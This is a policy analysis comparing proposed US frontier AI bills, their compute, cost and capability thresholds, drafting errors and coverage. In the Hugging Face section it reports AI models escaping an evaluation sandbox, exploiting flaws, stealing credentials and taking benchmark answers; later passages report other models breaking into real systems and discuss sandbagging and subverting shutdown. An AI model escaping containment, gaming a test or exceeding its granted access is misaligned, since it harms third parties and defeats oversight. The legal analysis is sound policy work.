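Outside groups mostly welcomed the bill while asking for changes. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its auditing provisions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more reserved in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

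Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model and promotes it to lawmakers, wanted the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses earlier. This criticism is fair, because the bill gives the Secretary no power to restrict a model when a verification organization finds a serious weakness that doesn't yet pose an imminent catastrophic risk. In that case, any pressure on the developer has to come from the Under Secretary's rules.

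### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary may raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The bill requires a review at least every two years to determine "whether an increase is warranted". An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The bill's criteria for setting thresholds are inconsistent with the limits it places on the Under Secretary's power to set them. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't. The Under Secretary must also consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, changes in training costs, and inflation.

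Better algorithms let developers match today's models with less computing, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. The Under Secretary would have to take this into account but could not lower the threshold. The best available choice would be to leave it at 10^26, even if that was plainly too high.

Cheaper hardware lets more companies, many of them harmless, reach 10^26 operations, which may justify raising that threshold. But it also lets a dangerous developer stay below $1 billion in spending, which is a reason to lower the dollar amounts. Inflation is the only clear reason for a rule that allows increases but not decreases. At 3% inflation a year, $50 million today would be equivalent to about $67 million in ten years.

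The sponsors may have wanted to assure small companies that an official could not bring them into the system later. An official sympathetic to the industry could shrink the bill's coverage alone, but lowering a threshold to cover smaller models would take another law. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, requires congressional approval for a change in either direction.

Raising the compute threshold would have the largest effect, because all three tiers depend on it. If the threshold were 10^27 operations, a company that had spent $20 billion but whose largest model used 6 × 10^26 would no longer have any duties under the bill. The Secretary could also no longer issue an emergency order against its models, however dangerous they were.

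### Errors in the cross-references

The sponsors posted a text dated July 22, the day before they introduced the bill. Its definitions are numbered (1) to (22), but other provisions cite them by letter. For example, the definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications in "subsection (l)" of a section that has no lettered subsections.

The letters in the references follow the order of the definitions. The twelfth letter, (l), corresponds to the twelfth definition, "frontier model", and (o) and (v) likewise correspond to large and very large frontier developers. Someone evidently changed the format without updating the references, and a court would have little trouble working out what they mean.

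Two other references could have practical effects unless the official print or a later version corrects them. Before raising a threshold, the Under Secretary must consider the effect on entities "subject to sections 5 and 6". Section 5 covers verification, and section 6 provides only that the duties of large and very large developers are cumulative. The basic reporting duties are in section 4, so the clause, read literally, leaves out the smallest frontier developers, which have the most to gain from a higher compute threshold. The sponsors probably meant sections 4 and 5.

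The other error is in the list of violations for which a very large developer can be fined. The list includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and places no duty on developers, but omits subsection (l), which requires developers to keep their assessment records for five years. A developer that destroyed its records might therefore avoid a fine under this clause.

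### Changes sought since July

Representative Suhas Subramanyam (Democrat, Virginia), an original cosponsor, called the bill "not perfect" when it was introduced. A month later he was seeking a September markup, the committee session where members amend a bill and vote on it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted new language on containment because of the Hugging Face incident. Containment means keeping an AI system inside its developer's testing environment.

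The July text deals with these incidents mainly through disclosure. Representative Erin Houchin (Republican, Indiana), another cosponsor, said in the July release that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A large developer's framework must cover the security of model weights and the response to incidents, but the bill doesn't expressly require isolated test environments. A containment rule would try to prevent an escape rather than ensure that the government learns of it within 72 hours. It would do the most good in the lowest tier, because a small laboratory's agents can break into another company's systems as easily as a large laboratory's can.

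The markup did not happen in September. Saxena reported that Obernolte told an industry audience on September 17 that he hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan then began revising the bill. On November 19 she released an outline under which stronger state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The rewrite would also widen the rules on reporting incidents and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI with people doing little of the work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes these details to Politico.

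The July definitions don't cover recursive self-improvement well. A large developer has to report catastrophic risks from internal use, but a model that designs its successor hasn't helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control. The developer could conclude that there was nothing to report until the successor did one of those things. With a separate disclosure duty, the government would learn how much of the developer's research was being done by AI, even before any harm was foreseeable.

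If the new duties apply only to large developers, a laboratory with no revenue yet could automate its research without disclosing it. Companies that hope to improve their models quickly before selling anything are among the more likely to do this.

Disclosure is also modest compared with the measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. They judged Trahan's revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main frontier AI proposals in early December because it has no binding federal safety standards. As of December 4, 2026, Trahan was still discussing the new version with Obernolte.

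## Training cost and revenue in the AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, sets its thresholds in dollars instead of computing operations. On November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

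### Which systems and companies the bill covers

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US market price of cloud computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that price. A "covered entity" has to meet all of these conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
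- It makes that technology available to third parties through a hosted service, a programmatic interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it had at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year.

For the first figure, the bill uses the word "developed", which is broader than Broadband Breakfast's description of it as the cost of training. If a company uses $70 million worth of computing for a final training run and $40 million for the experiments and failed runs that led to it, the total is $110 million and the system is probably covered. The bill has no rule for experiments that contributed to several models.

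The definition can include companies that have never trained a model. A software company might build a customer-service product on a model it licenses from OpenAI and earn $600 million a year from the product. The company could be a covered entity because it operates a system that incorporates covered technology and offers it to others. But it could only cut off its own customers, because the model runs on OpenAI's servers.

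Publishing a model's weights for download probably doesn't count as offering it through a hosted service. Leaving these models out makes some sense, since no developer can switch off copies on other people's computers, but they are also the hardest to stop. Lieu seems to be concerned instead with models whose developers keep the weights to themselves. In CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he blamed recent hacks on "advanced closed-weight models".

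### The shutdown duty and the government's orders

A covered entity would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the rules within 90 days of enactment. It would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. With an earlier version, a hospital that uses a model to schedule operations could continue to do so.

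The Secretary could order a company to use these controls after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
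- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The response has to be proportionate to the incident. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't decide within five days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for violating an emergency order, and $2 million a day for other violations.

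An order under the bill requires an actual incident, although a minor one could be enough because a loss-of-control scenario doesn't have to cause damage. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation overstated the government's power when he endorsed the bill. He said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Lieu's office, that it would let the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in describing the controls CISA might require companies to have.

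### Converting $100 million into operations

Comparing this bill with the others requires converting its dollar threshold into operations:

operations = ($100 million ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × chip speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second performs 4 × 10^14 at 40% utilization. If it rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10^11 chip-seconds, which is enough for 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

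On these assumptions, the cost threshold corresponds to somewhat fewer than the 10^26 operations in the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A system that took 8 × 10^25 operations to develop would have used about $111 million of computing, so it would be a covered technology under the AI Kill Switch Act but fall below the threshold in the other two bills.

The result depends heavily on the price:

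| Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $100 million | Operations at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 25 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| $2.00 | 50 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $1.00 | 100 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | 200 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

The Secretary therefore has a good deal of discretion in choosing the "prevailing" price. Cloud companies usually charge less per hour under a long contract than for short-term use. If the short-term price were $4 and the contract price $2, choosing the contract price would double the computing a developer could use without being covered.

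A developer with 20% utilization needs twice as many chip-hours for the same training as one with 40%, so its training cost reaches $100 million at 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The bill could therefore cover only the less efficient of two companies that train equally capable models.

Because the bill measures training cost at market prices rather than by actual spending, a company that trains on its own chips can't avoid coverage by showing that it spent less than the cloud price. In this respect, the bill treats companies equally.

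### What happens when computing gets cheaper

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold buys more operations. If the price per operation fell by 30% a year, the threshold in the example would rise from 7.2 × 10^25 operations to about 4.3 × 10^26 in five years. A system that took 4 × 10^26 operations to develop, more than five times the original threshold, would then be exempt. The threshold in operations can rise even if hourly rents increase. If a chip two and a half times as fast rented for $3 an hour instead of $2, the original threshold would rise to 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

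Better training methods, which weaken any compute threshold, add to the effect. If training efficiency tripled and computing prices fell by 30% every year, $100 million would buy about twice as many operations after two years, and each operation would accomplish nine times as much. A model trained for just under $100 million could then match one that would have needed about 18 times as much computing as $100 million bought at the start.

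The bill also doesn't specify which date's computing price applies. Developing a system with 10^26 operations costs about $139 million at $2 a chip-hour but only $97 million at $1.40. If the current price applies, that price drop would remove an unchanged system from coverage. Using the price at the time of development would avoid this, though newer systems developed with the same number of operations could still fall outside coverage as computing gets cheaper.

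The bill's revenue test already keeps the rules away from companies with modest budgets, so the rising threshold is not needed for that purpose. The sponsors could have set the first threshold in operations without extending the rules to any company that earns less than $500 million from its technology.

The annual updates to the definitions might solve the problem of falling prices, because the bill doesn't prevent the department from lowering the dollar figure or replacing it with a number of operations. The department must consider the burden on small businesses, national security capabilities and how companies make model weights available. Unlike the officials in the FRONTIER Act, it could either raise or lower its thresholds. But the bill doesn't require it to offset falling prices, and a Secretary who wanted fewer rules could leave the figure at $100 million.

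### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these definitions because the bill's sponsors cite it. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with their usual safeguards reduced (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's solutions, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to take the solutions from its production database.

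OpenAI identified two models in the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. It later described the main model as internal-only and "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol" (OpenAI, August 2026). Sol was OpenAI's flagship, so both models very likely cost more than $100 million in computing. The other parts of the definitions are harder to apply to these models.

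On a narrow reading of the revenue test, neither model was covered. The prototype had no customers. Sol had customers but could not have earned anything in 2025, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published for its launch, is dated July 9.

The text can also be read more broadly. A company becomes a covered entity through one product with enough revenue, but it must then be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the bill defines a covered technology only by its computing cost. OpenAI almost certainly earned more than $500 million in 2025 from an earlier model. If it still offered that model in July 2026, it would have been a covered entity and, on this reading, would have had to be able to stop the prototype too.

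The wider reading makes more sense. Suppose a company releases a model in March 2027, earns $2 billion from it by December and replaces it the following February. Under the narrow reading, the bill would cover the model only for its last few weeks on sale, and the newest model would usually be exempt. Still, the sponsors' press release refers to future cases in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", which suggests they were mainly thinking of products.

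Even if OpenAI was covered, the Secretary could have issued an order only after a covered incident, and the bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The breach began during such a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The better reading is that the exclusion stopped applying when the models got out, because otherwise a model could escape from a test and kill people without causing a covered incident. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the evaluation was arguably still running.

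It is also unclear whether the models pursued an unintended goal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI had told the models to exploit software, and they were trying to solve the assigned problems. However, OpenAI later said their actions were misaligned with the goals of those tasks, and stealing the answers defeats the purpose of a test. The bill gives unauthorized changes to safety restrictions as an example of loss of control, which might also cover breaking out of a test environment. The damage alone would probably not have been enough to qualify. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of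 internal datasets and several credentials, and that Hugging Face found no evidence that its public models were changed.

So there is a reasonable case that the bill would have covered the breach, but OpenAI would have had several arguments against coverage. A laboratory with no products would not need these arguments, because it could not be a covered entity.

In its annual updates, the department may change the definitions of a covered entity and a covered technology, so it could drop the revenue test for laboratories with dangerous unreleased models. But it cannot change the definition of a covered incident, which contains the exclusion for testing.

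### The sponsors' reasons and the missing reply

The timing probably explains some of the mismatch. The bill text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the cause. When the sponsors later announced the bill, they cited the intrusion and claimed in their release that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" it.

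The release makes the same claim about an episode in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Lieu argued in an op-ed that the government had to improvise with a trade tool that offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill does offer more options, but the discovery alone would not have allowed the Secretary to use them, because a weak safeguard is not a covered incident.

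Neither sponsor explains the revenue test in the release. Lieu mainly argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transportation. That helps explain a focus on widely used systems, where a malfunction could affect many customers at once. Moran called for "achievable policy", and a bill that leaves small companies alone is easier to pass. The instruction to consider small businesses in the annual updates also suggests an effort to limit the burden on them. These points don't justify exempting a large company's unreleased models, which can also take actions.

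Thierer's broader objection is that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July breach supports his point about speed, since Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own servers when OpenAI's team made contact. An order could still have kept OpenAI from running the prototype again. The duty to maintain shutdown controls doesn't depend on the government deciding quickly, but it helps only if the company notices the problem.

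According to Broadband Breakfast, it was still an open question in late November whether the bill would apply to an incident that began in internal testing. Lieu had apparently not answered it publicly. He was drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which could set rules for models before their release.

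## Capability definitions in the bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act prohibits building AI systems with certain abilities, regardless of how much computing power or money goes into them. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23 as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Both versions were in committee after the November elections, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*.

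Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in the Romney bill. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and cancels its charter. Because the penalties are so severe, the exact definition of superintelligence matters, but published accounts of it differ.

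### Two alternative tests

The sponsors' release of September 23, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that meets either of these tests:

- It exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains.
- It has the capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

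A system needs to meet only one of the two tests. It would meet the first if it outperformed people at most mental work, even if it had never shown any sign of being dangerous. A system that is poor at law and literature would still meet the second if it could design and release a lethal pandemic.

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on September 3 set a lower threshold. Its first test covered a system that matches human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. WLRN used this summary and paraphrased "disempowerment" in the second test as the ability to dominate humans.

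The difference between matching and exceeding human performance could already matter. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI usually means a system that equals human reasoning. If Astra does qualify, the September 3 wording would arguably have banned a product already on sale, but the later wording might not.

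The sponsors have not explained the change. The higher bar is probably in the bill itself, not just a loose paraphrase in the press release. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press story, also describes the first test as exceeding human ability, and the Associated Press received the bill before other news organizations.

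Neither wording specifies which humans a system should be compared with. If a system beat the typical worker in 70 of 100 occupations but the best worker in only 20, it would exceed human performance in most domains when compared with typical workers, but fall well short when compared with the best. The result also depends on how evaluators divide mental work into domains, since counting each branch of mathematics separately would favor a system that is good at mathematics.

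### Precursor characteristics

Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the definition differently. It presents superintelligence itself as defined by the ability to accelerate AI research, to access secured digital or physical systems without authorization, and to continue operating when a person tries to shut the system down, "among other criteria".

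Abilities such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks are more likely precursors or similar dangerous capabilities than defining features of superintelligence. According to the sponsors' release, a proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of these capabilities and, separately, the destruction of artificial superintelligence. If the ability to subvert shutdown commands made a system a superintelligence, the department would have to destroy the system, so there would be no reason to provide for removing the ability.

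The accounts also differ on whether one precursor is enough. Crowell & Moring joins its criteria with "and", while MeriTalk describes a ban on systems that surpass human intelligence, can overthrow governments "or" have dangerous capabilities. In the release, Casar spoke of halting particular capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons or developing new AI in place of humans, which suggests that any one of them would be enough. A court would go by the text of the bill, and whether it uses "and" or "or" could settle the question.

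If one precursor is enough to trigger the ban, some of them are broad enough to cover ordinary software. Any chatbot can deceive a person, and so can a poker program that bluffs. An AI agent that edits its own configuration file has modified its functions in some sense. The sponsors presumably mean something more serious, such as a system that hides its abilities from its developer, but a criminal ban would need to state that limit.

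### The temporary pause

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the new department is running and has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Landes reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The sponsors' release does not include this figure, so it is less certain than the rest of the definition.

A threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the lower threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. About 30 public models had passed it by April 2025, according to estimates that Kumar and Manning cite.

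The ban and the pause can apply to different systems. A laboratory training a model with 8 × 10^24 operations could continue during the pause, but the permanent ban would still apply if the model proved capable of overthrowing the government. The pause would cover a chatbot trained with 3 × 10^25 operations even if it was far from superintelligent. After the pause, its developer could resume work under the department's rules.

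Those rules would amount to a licensing system. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Companies building ordinary advanced systems would therefore still have duties under the bill after the pause, even if nobody came close to building a superintelligence.

Because the end of the pause is tied to the department's rules, an administration that wanted faster AI development would have a reason to set up the department promptly. An administration that dislikes regulation can usually weaken a law by writing the rules slowly, but here delay would prolong the pause. The administration could also write weak rules quickly, unless Congress set minimum requirements for them.

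### Three requirements in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also defines artificial superintelligence, but a system must have, or be easy to modify to have, all three of these characteristics:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
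- It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly circumvent human control, with substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

The second characteristic closely resembles the first test in Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, which also had the provision about easy modification. Sanders and Casar may have started from the earlier bill and made part of its definition sufficient on its own.

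| | Sanders–Casar, summary of September 3, 2026 | Sanders–Casar, release of September 23, 2026 | Hawley–Blumenthal, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Matches or exceeds | Exceeds | Matches or exceeds |
| Breadth | Broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains | Most domains or tasks |
| Other criteria | Able to disempower humanity | Able to destroy or disempower humanity | Long autonomous operation; potential self-modification beyond human control |
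| How the criteria combine | Either is enough | Either is enough | All are necessary |
| Consequence | Permanent ban | Permanent ban | Study and recommendations |

A system that surpasses people at most mental work but cannot modify itself would be a superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's bill but not under Hawley and Blumenthal's. The same is true of a system that could start a devastating pandemic but is mediocre at everything else.

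The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the stricter definition but much milder consequences, because it would not make building superintelligence a crime. Under the bill, the Energy Department's program would help Congress determine whether controlled AI systems could reach superintelligence and, if superintelligence seemed likely to arise, propose ways to prevent or manage it.

The vague wording of the third characteristic is tolerable in research. Researchers can study whether a system could "potentially" do something that might "plausibly" circumvent control and report how uncertain they are, but a jury has to decide whether the defendant is guilty.

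### The case for defining by capability

The best reason to use a capability definition is that it applies directly to the danger. If Congress wants to prevent a machine that can take power from people, it can ban such machines. Lawmakers who set a threshold in training operations are only guessing which models might become one. Under a capability definition, a developer can't avoid the ban by stopping its training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations or by distilling a large model into a small one.

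The ban on superintelligence also covers a laboratory with no customers, which the AI Kill Switch Act and the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act do not. It applies to development as well as deployment, so Crowell & Moring describes it too narrowly as a bar on release.

Capability definitions don't go out of date as hardware gets cheaper. A system that can overthrow the government is equally dangerous whether its training cost $10 billion or $10 million. But the comparison with human performance is less stable, because people now do much of their work with AI tools. If "human" performance includes that help, the standard rises whenever the tools improve.

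A ban defined by capability could also be easier to propose to other countries. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and a government could reject American views on training compute and still agree that nobody should build a machine humans can't control. Compliance would be harder to check, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure what a secret model can do.

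Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the sponsors that the ban "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach".

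### Applying the break-in criterion to the incidents of 2026

Crowell & Moring's second criterion, the capacity to access secured systems without authorization, can be tested against what developers have published about their own models. MeriTalk summarizes disclosures from three companies:

- OpenAI acknowledged that the models that broke into Hugging Face had also accessed four other publicly available services.
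- Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments that other companies ran, and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.
- A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test's configuration gave it internet access.

A court or agency would first have to find that the systems were "secured". The criterion sets no minimum level of security, so a server with the password "1234" might count. Breaking into such a server would be weak evidence of a dangerous ability, because simple programs have been guessing passwords for decades. OpenAI's models exploited previously unknown flaws, which is much stronger evidence.

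The access would also have to be unauthorized. Judges have experience with this question because the main federal law against hacking uses the phrase "without authorization". The companies' disclosures would settle the question in most of these cases. A developer might argue that it had authorized its model to attack test targets, but it could not authorize an attack on someone else's servers.

The hardest thing to determine would be what has the "capacity". A model may be able to break into a server only with internet access, special software and hundreds of copies working together. One could argue that the model lacks the capacity without them, or that it has the capacity and only needs an opportunity. Safeguards raise the same problem. OpenAI had reduced its models' usual safeguards for the test, so the version it sold to the public might have refused to attempt the break-in. Beyer's 2023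 transparency bill addressed the safeguards problem by counting dangerous capabilities even when safeguards try to keep users from accessing them.

On a literal reading, all three companies had models that met this criterion by the summer of 2026. None of the incidents comes close to showing that a model could disempower humanity. If this criterion alone defined superintelligence, the bill would ban existing systems that few people would call superintelligent. If the ability is a precursor, the department would supervise its removal, which would also be a problem for legitimate users, such as a bank that could use a model to find and repair flaws in its software.

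The criterion about accelerating AI research has a similar problem of degree. If 100 researchers with an AI assistant do the work of 120, the assistant has accelerated AI research, but ordinary software for finding errors in code can do that too. The agency would have to estimate how fast the work would have gone without the system, then decide how much acceleration is too much. Casar's description of AI developing new AI "instead of humans" is narrower and more useful, because an agency could examine which decisions people still make.

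### Timing, testing and access

A developer can't be certain before a training run what the finished model will be able to do. It can extrapolate from smaller models, but new abilities sometimes appear earlier than expected. A company could therefore violate a ban on developing superintelligence without realizing it until afterward.

According to the sponsors' release, the penalties also cover attempts, which partly addresses this problem. Under ordinary criminal law, an attempt requires intent and a substantial step toward the crime. That would be fairly easy to show for a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which is named for its goal, but much harder for one that wanted a better coding assistant and accidentally built something more powerful.

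The pause and the review of development plans would be the main practical limits before training, when nobody can measure a system's capability. The permanent ban would let the government act on what it later finds in a finished system. Combining them makes more sense than using either alone, but it means the bill still relies on a compute threshold if Landes is right about the figure.

Tests of the same finished system can give different results. A model might complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks with one attempt at each, and 75% with ten attempts at each and better software. A developer could honestly report the first result and the department the second. Good results show that a model has an ability, but a model that does badly may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right way to use it. A model might also do badly on purpose, which is one of the behaviors the Hawley–Blumenthal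 bill calls scheming.

The developer also controls the model and most of the evidence. The new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, but would need access to unreleased versions to do this well. Without that access, a company would have a reason not to test for banned abilities, since it would then have no bad results to hand over. Companies would probably also make more modest public claims. Brockman's remark about AGI is good publicity for a new product, but a prosecutor could quote a similar remark under a criminal ban.

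### Fair notice

The Constitution's due process guarantee requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids. Landes mentions that the definition needs to survive constitutional scrutiny, and the 20-year sentence makes a challenge almost certain.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a type of crime presented a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk or to decide how much was too much. The Court distinguished this from laws that apply a similar standard to what a defendant actually did. A prosecution for building superintelligence would not fit clearly into either category. The defendant would have built a real system, but the charge could depend on whether that system was capable of destroying humanity, which nobody could test directly.

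Requiring that the defendant knew the system met the definition would help, but the meaning of "most domains" would still be unclear. The department could also publish the tests it would use and the scores that would count as exceeding human performance. Companies would then know the rule in advance, but they might train their models to score just below the limit.

The Romney bill is safer because it imposes prison only on someone who knowingly deploys a model after the Commerce office has prohibited it, so the defendant has already received a specific order. Congress could do the same for superintelligence by letting the department order a developer to stop and making it a crime to disobey. This would be fairer to someone who makes an honest mistake, but the department would have to find the system in time.

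### Khanna's planned bill on recursive self-improvement

Representative Ro Khanna (Democrat, California), a cosponsor of the Sanders–Casar bill, plans a separate Human Control Over AI Act. Crowell & Moring, citing news reports, reported on November 18, 2026, that it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would instead require disclosure and audits of work on recursive self-improvement.

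Khanna's definition would depend on one ability, self-improvement, rather than a comparison with people across most domains, so evaluators would have an easier task. But many models can already help write their successors' code, so the bill would have to specify how much of the work a model must be able to do without people. It would also have to specify whether a model is "capable" of self-improvement if its developer hasn't given it the computing power to train anything.

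According to Crowell & Moring, Khanna's plan would also make it a crime to deploy AI that goes on to wipe out civilian populations, and would call this "crimes against humanity." A court could establish that outcome far more easily than it could establish what a model might do, but only after a catastrophe. Criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards could apply before any catastrophe. An employee usually knows whether a system is authorized, even when nobody knows exactly what it can do.

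## What the definitions catch and miss when applied to the same systems

Applying every bill to the same six hypothetical systems shows how much the bills' coverage differs. Small changes to the assumptions can change the results.

### Six hypothetical systems

- Résumé tool: A large private employer uses a small program to reject job applicants without human review. The program's maker built it for hiring and trained it with about 10^18 operations.
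- Grid controller: An investor-owned utility runs a model trained with 10^17 operations that opens and closes switches on part of a power grid. A mistake could black out a hospital. The Secretary of Homeland Security has determined that this part of the grid is critical infrastructure.
- Biology model: A start-up trained a model with several billion parameters, using 10^24 operations. It designs proteins, including toxins, and does nothing else. Each month 20,000 researchers use it online to make 200,000 designs.
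- Open model: A company with almost no revenue trained a general language model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It publishes the weights but not the training data, and offers no hosted version. People download the model 12 million times a month.
- Flagship: A company trained a general model with 3 × 10^26 operations and has sold online access to it for two years. The model has 100 million monthly users, all of whom reach it through the company's servers. The company earned $20 billion last year, including $8 billion from this model, and has spent $25 billion on AI development in three years.
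- Unreleased model: The same company has trained a larger general model with 6 × 10^26 operations. Only employees use it, mainly for programming and research. They are still refining it, and the company plans to sell it in six months.

The three general models are good at finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Nobody uses them or the biology model for a purpose on the Thune–Klobuchar lists. Computing costs $2 per chip-hour, and the chips run at the same speed and 40% utilization as in the earlier conversion of the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold.

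The results are based on the Thune–Klobuchar text that the Commerce Committee reported in 2024 and the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, not Trahan's later revision. For the superintelligence bill, they are based on published accounts, including Landes's report that the pause would apply above 10^25 operations. "Uncertain" means the wording supports more than one answer.

| Bill | Résumé tool | Grid controller | Biology model | Open model | Flagship | Unreleased model |
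|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar (S. 3312) | Uncertain | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 2023 transparency bill (H.R. 6881) | No | No | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Romney (S. 5616) | No | No | No | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (S. 2938) | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 transparency bill (H.R. 8094) | No | No | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes | Uncertain |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
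| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | No | No | No | No | Yes | Uncertain |
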